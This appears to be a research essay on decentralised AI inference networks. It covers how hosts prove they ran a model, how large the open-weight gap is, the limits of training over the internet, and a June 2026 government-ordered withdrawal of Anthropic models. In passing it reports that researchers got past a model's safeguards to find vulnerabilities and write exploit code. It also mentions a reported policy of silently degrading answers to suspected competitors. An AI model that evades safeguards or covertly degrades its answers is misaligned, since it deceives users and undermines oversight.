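In a challenge-and-dispute scheme, the network accepts an answer unless somebody objects. *TAO* (2025) adapts this idea to AI models. The two sides compare their intermediate results at several points, find the stretch where the results differ, and repeat the process within that stretch until they have narrowed the dispute to a single operation. A coordinator then checks only that operation, allowing for rounding. If the mathematical limits on rounding are too loose to settle the dispute, a committee votes. The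 loser pays a penalty. The scheme takes little extra work when nobody objects, but at least one honest party has to re-run jobs to know when to object.

A host can instead supply a mathematical proof, which a checker can verify without running the model. Everyone first agrees on a short code that identifies the weights. The host runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem. It then turns every step into equations. The checker tests the equations at random points, where a false result would almost certainly fail. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true, so a developer could use one without exposing its weights.

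These proofs have become much faster to produce. Ong and colleagues estimated that an earlier system, zkLLM, would need 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, assuming a separate proof for every token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model with one proof, which takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip.

That is still 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. Proving costs 6.4 cents per request, or about $16 per million tokens, while BeeNet charges 8 cents per million for its answers. The proof is about 140 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. The whole-number version also differs slightly from the original model, and the two agree on the top choice of next token in only 86 per cent of positions. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, but this matters little for open weights. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which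 does hide the weights and handles a 400-billion-parameter model, although each proof checks only one token by default.

Other methods reduce the computation needed for verification by checking less or by involving the user's own computer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to all its intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds but reveals only those along a path through the model. This spot check takes 12 milliseconds. *Maverick* (2026) lets a laptop hand the heavy multiplications to an untrusted server and verify the results. The laptop produced 7 to 15 tokens per second from Llama 4, a model too large for it to run alone.

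In September 2026, Ansari rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference as "requires R&D", or roughly five to ten years away. Sable's price supports that rating for everyday requests, but a network could already afford an occasional proof to settle a dispute about a model of this size.

### Hiding the prompt as well

Proof that a host ran the right model doesn't stop it reading the prompt. Cryptographers can encrypt a prompt or split it among several parties so that the machines compute on data they can't read, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both approaches add significant overhead. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, propose a more efficient protocol, and *Maverick* has a separate privacy mode. The remedy already on sale is the trusted execution environment, or enclave,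 which addresses both problems:

1. The host starts the model inside the isolated area. The hardware encrypts the area's memory with keys that the host's own software never has.
2. The chips measure the software loaded at the start and sign the result with keys that trace back to the manufacturer. This signed report is the attestation.
3. The user's software checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the published value for the correct software and weights.
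4. Only then does it encrypt and send the prompt, as in Chutes' scheme.

Users then have to trust the chip maker instead of the host, as Cai and colleagues point out. Somebody must also publish the software and the correct measurements, or users have nothing to compare the report with. The report covers only what the machine loaded at the start, so it is weaker evidence than a certificate that ties each answer to its prompt and weights. Ansari estimates that such certificates are also five to ten years away.

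Enclaves add far less overhead than proofs, though estimates vary. Cai and colleagues ran one small test, and the abstract of *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) gives another figure for the same type of chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) report more recent measurements.

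| Measured by | Chip | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | H100 | 15% with one request at a time, 3% with 64 |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model, 17% for a 30-billion one |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% when well configured, 30–40% with standard software |

Most of the loss comes from encrypting traffic to and from the chip, so software that communicates with the chip less often loses less. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and their best figures depend on modified software. Wang and colleagues also found that users waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token. All four tests used data-centre chips. Enclaves need hardware with built-in support for them, which gives large hosts another advantage over people with spare gaming cards.

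Ansari rated enclave attestation as "near-term", or two to three years away, because the technology works but the large AI companies don't offer it through their ordinary model interfaces. Chutes already offers it, labelling the models that run in enclaves and supplying the attestation evidence on request. It also gives a 25 per cent discount to users who send their requests to a different address, where it records prompts and answers for research. Enclaves have weaknesses. NVIDIA's own white paper, as quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which matter when the possible attacker owns the machine.

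### What a regulator could see

A regulator can read an attestation report just as a customer can. If a law required hosts to run only certain versions of a model, a host could use the report to show that it had loaded a permitted version, without letting an inspector into the building. The report would identify the model and the software around it, but not the users or their requests.

The same enclave hides the prompt from the host, so a host could prove that it runs an approved model but be unable to see that a customer is using it to plan a crime. Monitoring would have to happen before the user's software encrypts the prompt, or inside the enclave, where attestation could confirm that a filter was present.

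These checks all depend on hosts agreeing to take part. Ansari found that none of the 20 mechanisms in the study, including attestation, was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the hosts itself.

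## How close to the frontier are the models these networks can run?

Hosts need a copy of a model's weights to run it, so a network cannot run closed models such as Claude or GPT, however much hardware it adds. (A gateway could resell access to a closed model, but the developer would still receive every request.) How much power a network can take from the leading companies therefore depends on how good the best open-weight models are and whether somebody keeps publishing them.

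### Measuring the gap in months

Researchers usually express the gap as the time since a closed model first performed as well as the best open one does now. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day when a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

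On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The delay grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, so release-day figures understate how far behind open models usually are. Closed models can also improve a lot in three months. They took 84 days to get from Ergo's level to Kimi's, a difference of 14 points. Another 93 days later, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was 31 points above Kimi.

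In cybersecurity the delay looks longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index that combines several security tests. The top open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That is between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

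The comparison also came before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested that model on three simulated computer networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it performed about as well as a closed model from June, which puts the delay behind closed models at about five months when the weights came out. Neither model completed the hardest network.

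Other comparisons mostly fall in the same range. Epoch AI has an average for general ability, and its *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compares how long a task each kind of model can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers models from before GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated forum post, separates tests that anyone can download from those with secret questions.

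| Measured by | What the comparison covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months; best American model, 6 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
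| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |

The last two rows are the least favourable to open models. Developers can tune a model for a public test or accidentally train it on the answers. Closed developers can do this too, but the longer delay on private tests suggests that public scores make open models look better than they are.

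The gap between open and closed models used to be much larger. SemiAnalysis scored models from each period against the best result of the time, which it set at 100. Llama 2, the leading open model of 2023, scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. The gap has not steadily narrowed since then. Epoch AI estimated that open models were an average of three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026.

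### Models that nobody outside has used

Most of these comparisons measure the lag from the closed model's public release, although its developer had the model earlier. If a company uses a model internally for two months before launch, an open model that matches it three months after launch is five months behind the company. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

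Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how access can lag behind capability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company gave this model only to trusted organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index includes the model and places it five points above GLM-5.3, but Raschka's method would leave it out.

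Chinese developers also have unreleased models. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and published the weights 12 days later. A comparison of the skill of Chinese and American laboratories should account for unreleased models on both sides. But a network can't use a model until its weights are published, so measuring how far networks are behind the frontier requires correcting only for unreleased closed models. The true gap is therefore larger than the published one, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

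### Fitting the best open models onto the hosts

A network may be unable to run the best open-weight model even though its weights are public. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1,500 gigabytes, but a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has only 640 gigabytes of memory. It wouldn't fit even at 2 bits, which would probably make its answers worse. To run the 4-bit version, a host would need three of these servers side by side, or one server whose chips have much more memory. Splitting it across gaming cards with 20 usable gigabytes each would take 75 cards, and at 50 milliseconds per hop, the network delay alone would be almost four seconds per token.

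Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 550 gigabytes, so it fits on one such server with 90 gigabytes to spare. A network whose hosts each have one of these servers is therefore about six months behind the public frontier, rather than three, unless a smaller Chinese model beats Ergo. Hosts with a single gaming card are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer card matched frontier models from up to a year earlier.

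### Dependence on the companies that publish weights

Large companies trained both Kimi and Ergo, and a network cannot control whether they publish the next version. Most of the important publishers are Chinese. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

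These companies have practical reasons to give their models away. Three days after Moonshot launched its earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that publishing the weights lets a model spread by running on other people's machines. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that free models attract investors and staff, and put pressure on expensive American rivals while the US restricts China's access to chips. A company with enough chips to serve everyone itself would have less reason to publish its weights.

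Alibaba has changed course more than once. In the spring of 2026 it offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its own cloud, and Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this shift to the companies' need to make money. *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* (Chang) describes Meta moving the same way. In August Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters, which *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) treats as part of a trend towards openness. In November it released Qwen4-Max but not its weights, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026).

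Given that record, one closed release doesn't establish a permanent retreat from open weights, but Qwen4-Max is still a loss for the networks. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that the model scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro in Alibaba's own coding results, so the best Chinese coding model may already be one that the networks can't run. Even open weights may start to cost money. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) describes a plan to charge large commercial users a share of what they earn from the model.

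The Chinese government could also limit foreign access to the country's models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that two people familiar with the talks said these could cover open models too. The officials had not decided anything, and any limits might apply only to future models. Later in July, President Xi Jinping called for both more openness in AI and "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't settled how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely, but thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests plausibly could.

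Safety concerns led Z.ai to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Such delays add to the time the networks already take to run new models.

If Chinese releases stopped tomorrow, the networks would keep Kimi K3.1 Pro, because nobody can recall copies already released. A year later, it would be 15 months behind the frontier. American models would soon become the better choice if Amazon and others kept publishing them, but those companies also have commercial reasons to stop.

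Open models may also find it harder to keep up with closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will gain an advantage by training continually on feedback from their users. The networks would add slightly to that advantage, because when people use Kimi through a network, Moonshot doesn't normally see what they asked or whether the answer helped.

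### Training a model over the internet

Networks could escape this dependence by training their own models. Developers usually divide training among groups of chips, each of which trains a copy of the model on different text. After every step, the groups exchange the changes they have computed for the weights. Epoch AI calculated that these exchanges would take about 5,000 years for a 671-billion-parameter model over home connections of 60 megabits per second.

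Engineers have two main ways to cut this down. The first is to synchronise less often, letting each machine train alone for up to 500 steps before the machines combine their changes. The second is to compress what the machines send. They can send each change as a 4-bit number instead of a 32-bit one, and send only the biggest changes, carrying the rest over to the next exchange. Exchanging every 500 steps, using 4-bit numbers and sending a quarter of the changes would together reduce 5,000 years to about four months.

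That is a theoretical calculation, and each saving reduces quality somewhat. The loss from infrequent synchronisation also grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If the pattern continued to 10,000 participants, they would need six times as much computing power as a data centre to train an equally good model.

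Epoch AI nevertheless expects much larger decentralised training runs to be technically feasible, but is more doubtful that networks can gather enough computers. As of December 2025, the largest completed runs had used between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, about 1,000 times less than its estimate for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. One of these runs produced INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect. Epoch AI estimates that it scores around 98 on the general capabilities index, compared with 169 for the leading closed models in October 2026. INTELLECT-1's age explains some of that difference, but a conventionally developed model from around the same time got similar results with 1.5 billion parameters.

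Decentralised runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, and frontier training about fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years, in 2031. Few things grow 20-fold a year for that long. Epoch AI looked at two precedents to see how far a network might get:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days. That is similar to GPT-4.
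- Bitcoin miners own equipment worth around $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, enough for a frontier model in 2025.

The second figure shows what a network might do if it could pay people as well as Bitcoin does, but it is little help in judging whether a training network could raise that money. Epoch AI concluded that decentralised training was unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

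The most ambitious run under way at the time was Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. Covenant AI was training it on its Templar network, the largest active one that Epoch AI found, using both infrequent synchronisation and compression. Templar had about 1/300 of the computing power of a frontier data centre. By the common rule of 20 tokens of training text per parameter, training a model of this size takes about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. On that assumption, Covenant-72B was a big step up from INTELLECT-1 but only level with the top of the earlier range. Staying on the 20-fold trend would require a run 20 times as large within a year.

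Networks are better suited to improving an existing model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts is inference, so separate machines can do it without constantly exchanging data. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines for INTELLECT-2, and those that produced attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. But the project started from the weights of QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by another developer. Prime Intellect then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

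### Weights that no participant holds in full

A network that trains a model and publishes it has trouble recovering the cost, because anyone can run a copy without paying. The network could instead split the weights among hosts during training and never put them back together. Each host would have a few layers, and people could use the complete model only through the network.

Pluralis Research has trained models split in this way, one with 8 billion parameters and one, on volunteers' machines, with 7.5 billion. Its method restricts the data passed between layers to a simpler form, which makes it up to 100 times smaller. Larger models should suit the approach better, because doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between layers but quadruples the computing, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

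Splitting the weights makes them harder to copy, though not impossible. If a network cut a model into 32 parts and gave each newcomer one at random, somebody who kept joining under new names would collect all 32 after about 130 attempts on average. The network could require a large deposit for each attempt or check people's identities, but either measure would also put off honest hosts. Splitting the weights also means that every answer has to go through the slow chain of machines, because no host can keep a whole copy.

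A closed developer might conceivably use a similar design, or trusted execution environments, to rent strangers' hardware without giving away its weights. But it would be risking its most valuable asset on machines that other people can physically take apart. The developer would still decide who could use the model, so its control over access would hardly weaken.

### Spending more computing on each answer

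A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by trying several times. Decentralised networks suit this approach because different hosts can work on separate attempts at once, and the delay between hosts doesn't matter.

Mozilla's figures give an idea of how many attempts it would take. They imply that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, at the same success rate. Take a task that a closed model completes half the time. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the open model succeeds with probability

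0.5<sup>1.74</sup> ≈ 0.30.

With n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.30)<sup>n</sup>,

which is 51 per cent for two attempts. The second attempt need not be expensive either. At launch, Moonshot charged half as much per token for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison.

This calculation favours open models. It assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that gets a problem wrong will often make the same mistake again. Users of the closed model can also pay for a second attempt, which raises its success rate from 50 to 75 per cent. The open model then needs four attempts to match it, and the extra cost rises with each further attempt they buy.

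Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. That is easy when a program passes its tests or an attack works. Researchers at Epoch AI, for example, got GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on versions that didn't yet have them, for about $1,000 each. Recognising success is much harder for a research plan or a piece of advice, where choosing the best of ten answers may take as much judgement as writing a good one. Repeated attempts also don't help much if a model almost never succeeds. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

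## Would the networks reduce the power of a few AI companies?

David and Daniil Liberman were directors of product at Snap, which makes Snapchat, before they helped create Gonka. In *We watched social media concentrate*, Liberman and Liberman (2026) recall that Snap lost ground to Instagram despite having what they considered the better product, because Meta, which owns Instagram, controlled the audience both apps needed. They think computing power plays the same role in AI. By their figures, Nvidia has 85 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, and three American firms run 63 per cent of the world's cloud capacity. They argue that an open network need not beat those firms, because it "makes the hyperscalers optional" (hyperscalers are the biggest cloud companies). The Libermans have an interest in this argument, since Gonka is the network they recommend.

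Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, worries more about who makes the decisions. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he warns of a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may work with the best models and on what. His example is an Anthropic policy under which a model's answers could be silently made worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. "Good intentions are not a governance system," he writes. However, he wants universities and companies to share frontier-scale computing power in a research commons, which an inference network would not provide.

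Singh and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab, argue that it is unreasonable to expect a small group of people to deploy AI for the rest of the world. They also object to central coordinators, because whoever coordinates a system controls access to it. Their plans extend well beyond inference. For example, they want hospitals to learn from one another's records without handing them over. Like Konwinski, they argue more convincingly that concentration is a problem than that inference networks would solve it.

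### How a network might shift power

The simplest mechanism is competition, because a customer who can go elsewhere need not accept one company's prices or refusals. Own Your Mind's *Chutes*, an anonymous but detailed review, compares Chutes's April 2026 prices with those of Together AI, a conventional host. Per million output tokens, Chutes charged $1.00 for DeepSeek V3.1 and $1.72 for Kimi K2.5, while Together AI charged $1.70 and $2.80. These discounts are substantial, but they undercut another host of open-weight models, not OpenAI or Anthropic.

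A network may also be harder to switch off, because if one host leaves, others can still serve the model. Even sceptics accept this. In *The Chip, Not the Code*, Gretzinger says that decentralisation does defeat the power to withdraw an existing open-weight model, and that it is a mistake to pretend otherwise.

Idle hardware could make it cheaper to enter the market. In *A Decentralized Network for High-Efficiency AI Compute*, Matveeva (2026), another of Gonka's creators, invites owners to join the network whenever their machines are idle. This helps firms that already own data-centre chips, but few others can meet Gonka's memory requirement. The Libermans also complain that people who write in languages other than English pay more because their prompts use more tokens. Gonka does not change this, because a given model divides a prompt into the same number of tokens wherever it runs.

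Supporters also promise people a say in how AI is run. The Libermans call Gonka "community-governed", but the description in Matveeva's slides, "Governance follows compute", is more exact, because hosts vote and people who only buy answers do not. Gonka involves more people in decisions than OpenAI does, but it gives ordinary users no more influence.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

An event in 2026 tested the argument about switching off. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model. Fable 5 had extensive safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the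 company would disable both models for everyone that evening. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26, and Fable 5's users regained theirs on July 1.

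Investors in decentralised AI saw this as proof of their case. Jake Brukhman, whose firm CoinFund backs several decentralised AI start-ups, said in The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*, "Their access to AI is at will." He is right that one letter to one company cut off users worldwide.

But a network could not have given those users Fable 5, because it didn't have the weights. It could have offered an open-weight model. Gonka already listed Kimi K2.6, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in the same week as the withdrawal, according to Kew's *Fable disappeared overnight*. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model, scored about as well as closed models had six months earlier, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), so Claude Opus 4.8 was probably a better substitute for most of Anthropic's customers. The order didn't cover Opus 4.8, and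 9to5Mac reported that new sessions would switch to it or to the user's default model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also still available.

Supporters can draw a stronger argument from Anthropic's account. When the company repeated the Amazon researchers' work with other models, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration. Anybody who wanted that capability could have got it from a network throughout the ban, though they could also have got it from an ordinary cloud firm.

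Cryptocurrency traders reacted more strongly than paying customers did. The Defiant reports that Bittensor's coin rose by up to 30 per cent within 12 hours of the shutdown and was still up 11 per cent after a week. Revenue at Chutes, which runs on Bittensor, fell from $494,548 in May to $375,758 in June and rose only slightly in July, according to DefiLlama (2026), a site that tracks cryptocurrency projects. These figures show no rush of new users, though other changes at Chutes could have hidden one.

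A network would have mattered more if the order had barred foreigners from every advanced American model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so a broader order is plausible. Even then, a programmer in Germany could have used GLM-5.2 through Z.ai or a European cloud firm. She would have needed a decentralised network only if those companies had also refused to serve her or their governments had stopped them. Some people are already in that position, for example because they live in a country under sanctions. A network would help them as long as its own gateway accepted their requests.

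### What the companies would keep

Gretzinger's main objection is that the networks distribute models that somebody else has to produce. Weights are files that can be copied anywhere, but training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of advanced chips wired together in one place, where a government can find and count them. He goes too far when he says that training over the internet effectively doesn't work. But the networks' own training runs have been far too small to produce a frontier model, so his main conclusion holds for now.

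Some supporters of decentralisation agree with much of this. For its report *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), the Decentralization Research Center interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives. It concluded that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but it found working alternatives everywhere else and argues that they don't have to match the frontier to be useful. A clinic that wants to summarise its notes privately may not care which company has the best model. But the clinic's independence takes little power from a company whose strength lies in work that only its model can do.

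But serving models accounts for about two-thirds of all AI computing, up from one-third in 2023, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. If thousands of independent hosts took over a large share of that work, the big cloud companies would lose customers. Nvidia might lose nothing, since the hosts would still have to buy chips.

The leading AI companies might not lose much revenue either. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to about 100 providers. *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (Vantage, 2026) estimates that DeepSeek handled 16.7 per cent of the service's tokens on November 27, 2026, but took only 3.9 per cent of the revenue, while OpenAI handled 4.9 per cent and took 26.4 per cent. That works out at about $4 per million tokens for OpenAI and 16 cents for DeepSeek. Some of the difference may reflect different kinds of work, but customers were willing to pay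 far more for some models even when a cheap open-weight one was available on the same website.

Activant Capital found that a model's place in intelligence rankings predicted how much OpenRouter's customers used it, while value for money did not. If this is right, cheaper access to the second-best model puts little pressure on the price of the best. The firm expects this to change as companies watch their bills more closely. Uber, for example, used up its annual budget for AI coding by April and then capped what each engineer could spend. The finding also may not hold for the whole market, because OpenRouter handles only 5 to 10 per cent of the world's AI tokens by Activant Capital's estimate, and its customers are disproportionately start-ups.

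Customers who turn to cheaper models can get them from conventional companies. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from about 2 per cent of OpenRouter's usage in mid-2025 to more than half of it a year later. Fireworks (2026), a conventional host, offers more than 200 open models and adds major new ones within hours of their release. Open weights may well be reducing the power of OpenAI and Anthropic, but decentralised networks account for little of that effect.

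*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures for the market, which depend on whether models become interchangeable and whether it stays very expensive to compete. If training becomes cheap and many companies catch up, models will be more like generic medicines. If each generation needs more money and data than the last, the largest companies will dominate. Inference networks might make it slightly cheaper to serve a model, but they have little effect on training costs, which matter much more to the outcome.

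### How much work the networks do

Chutes publishes unusually frank figures, which makes it a useful source of evidence about demand. *From Volume to Value* (Agar, 2026), written for the company, reports that Chutes's traffic fell by 45 per cent in six weeks, mostly because it stopped giving answers away. About 20 billion tokens a day had come from a free service that a sponsor paid for. Another 10 billion came from a free allowance for some 11,000 users, and 10 billion more from a privately hosted model that cost nine times what it earned. Three or four companies had also been routing their traffic through $20-a-month subscriptions, with up to $6,400 of usage on one account.

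Revenue fell by only a quarter over the same six weeks, and revenue per graphics chip rose from $4.05 to $5.89. Chutes was then processing about 7.1 million tokens for every dollar it took in. DefiLlama puts its revenue for March at $440,545, or about $14,200 a day, which implies roughly 100 billion tokens a day. Fireworks reported more than 40 trillion a day in July, about 400 times as many. (Activant Capital gives a lower figure for Fireworks, 25 trillion, which would still be 250 times as many.)

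Measured traffic on OpenRouter is lower still. Vantage recorded 9.6 billion tokens through Chutes on August 26, 2026, about 0.05 per cent of the roughly 18.4 trillion that all providers handled that day. Chutes also serves customers directly, so this isn't all its traffic. But if its total was still near 100 billion tokens a day, OpenRouter would have supplied only about a tenth of its tokens in August, yet three-quarters of its revenue at Vantage's estimate of $9,600 a day. That seems unlikely, so either Vantage overestimates the revenue or Chutes' total traffic had fallen well below its March level.

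| Service | Tokens a day | Revenue a day | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, a conventional host | over 40 trillion | about $2.7 million | July 2026 | Fireworks |
| Chutes, all customers | about 100 billion | about $14,200 | March 2026 | calculated from Agar and DefiLlama |
| Chutes on OpenRouter | 9.6 billion | $9,600 | August 26, 2026 | Vantage |
| AkashML on OpenRouter | 26.1 billion | $11,500 | August 26, 2026 | Vantage |
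| io.net on OpenRouter | 2.5 billion | $307 | August 26, 2026 | Vantage |

AkashML is the inference service of Akash, the hardware marketplace. Together, the three networks in the table handled about 0.2 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens that day. The true share may be higher, because other providers on OpenRouter may also use independent hosts, but it would have to be many times higher to threaten the leading companies much.

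Chutes' hosts still earn newly issued coins, although Agar promises "No subsidies", by which he means no free or underpriced use. Own Your Mind put this income at about 518 of Bittensor's coins a day in April. If that rate still held in mid-June, when each coin was worth $236, the hosts were receiving about $122,000 a day in coins, while customers were paying Chutes about $12,500 a day. Own Your Mind also cites an estimate by Pine Analytics that Chutes would have to charge $1.41 per million tokens to break even without the coins, whereas Together AI charges 88 cents for one popular model. If these figures are roughly right, Chutes can undercut its rivals only because of that subsidy.

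Gonka has published the size of its network but fewer figures for its traffic. Matveeva reports that it had more than 4,000 graphics chips in over 26 countries in April 2026. Even if all were as powerful as an H100, they would make up about one in 4,000 of the world's AI chips, by Epoch AI's count for late 2025. A small network could still be valuable as a rarely used reserve, but it would need enough capacity for the people who turned to it in a crisis. If every Gonka chip generated 967 tokens per second, the rate SemiAnalysis calculated for GLM-5 in a data centre, the network could produce about 330 billion tokens a day. Activant Capital reports that Meta's employees alone used 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 2.5 trillion a day. The comparison is rough because many of those were probably prompt tokens, which chips process faster than they generate new ones. Even so, Gonka in its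 present form could not take on the customers of a large AI company.

### Concentrated power or dangerous access

Even people who think the networks could succeed disagree about whether they should. Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the cryptocurrency investment firm Dragonfly, thinks their best use is to run existing open-weight models cheaply and privately, but he does not want them to offer everything. "This thing is basically a bazooka," he told The Defiant about a model with strong hacking skills. "I don't want North Korea to have Mythos." Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public, but it thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases only through a transparent and fair legal process. It says the June order was neither transparent nor fair.

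Illia Polosukhin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network NEAR, replies that to block a model is to try "to police the thought", when the law should punish what people do. This is a reasonable defence of someone who asks a model an uncomfortable question, but it is less convincing when the model can act. A criminal who uses a model to turn a published software fix into a working attack has much less work to do, and punishing him afterwards doesn't undo the damage to, for example, a hospital's computers.

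Konwinski takes the danger more seriously. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but thinks secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. He argues that aviation and medicine became safer because many capable people could challenge the accepted methods. That is a good reason to give hundreds of independent laboratories access to the best models, but a much weaker one for giving access to everyone. If a network requires only a username, no one can tell whether a user is a safety researcher or a thief.

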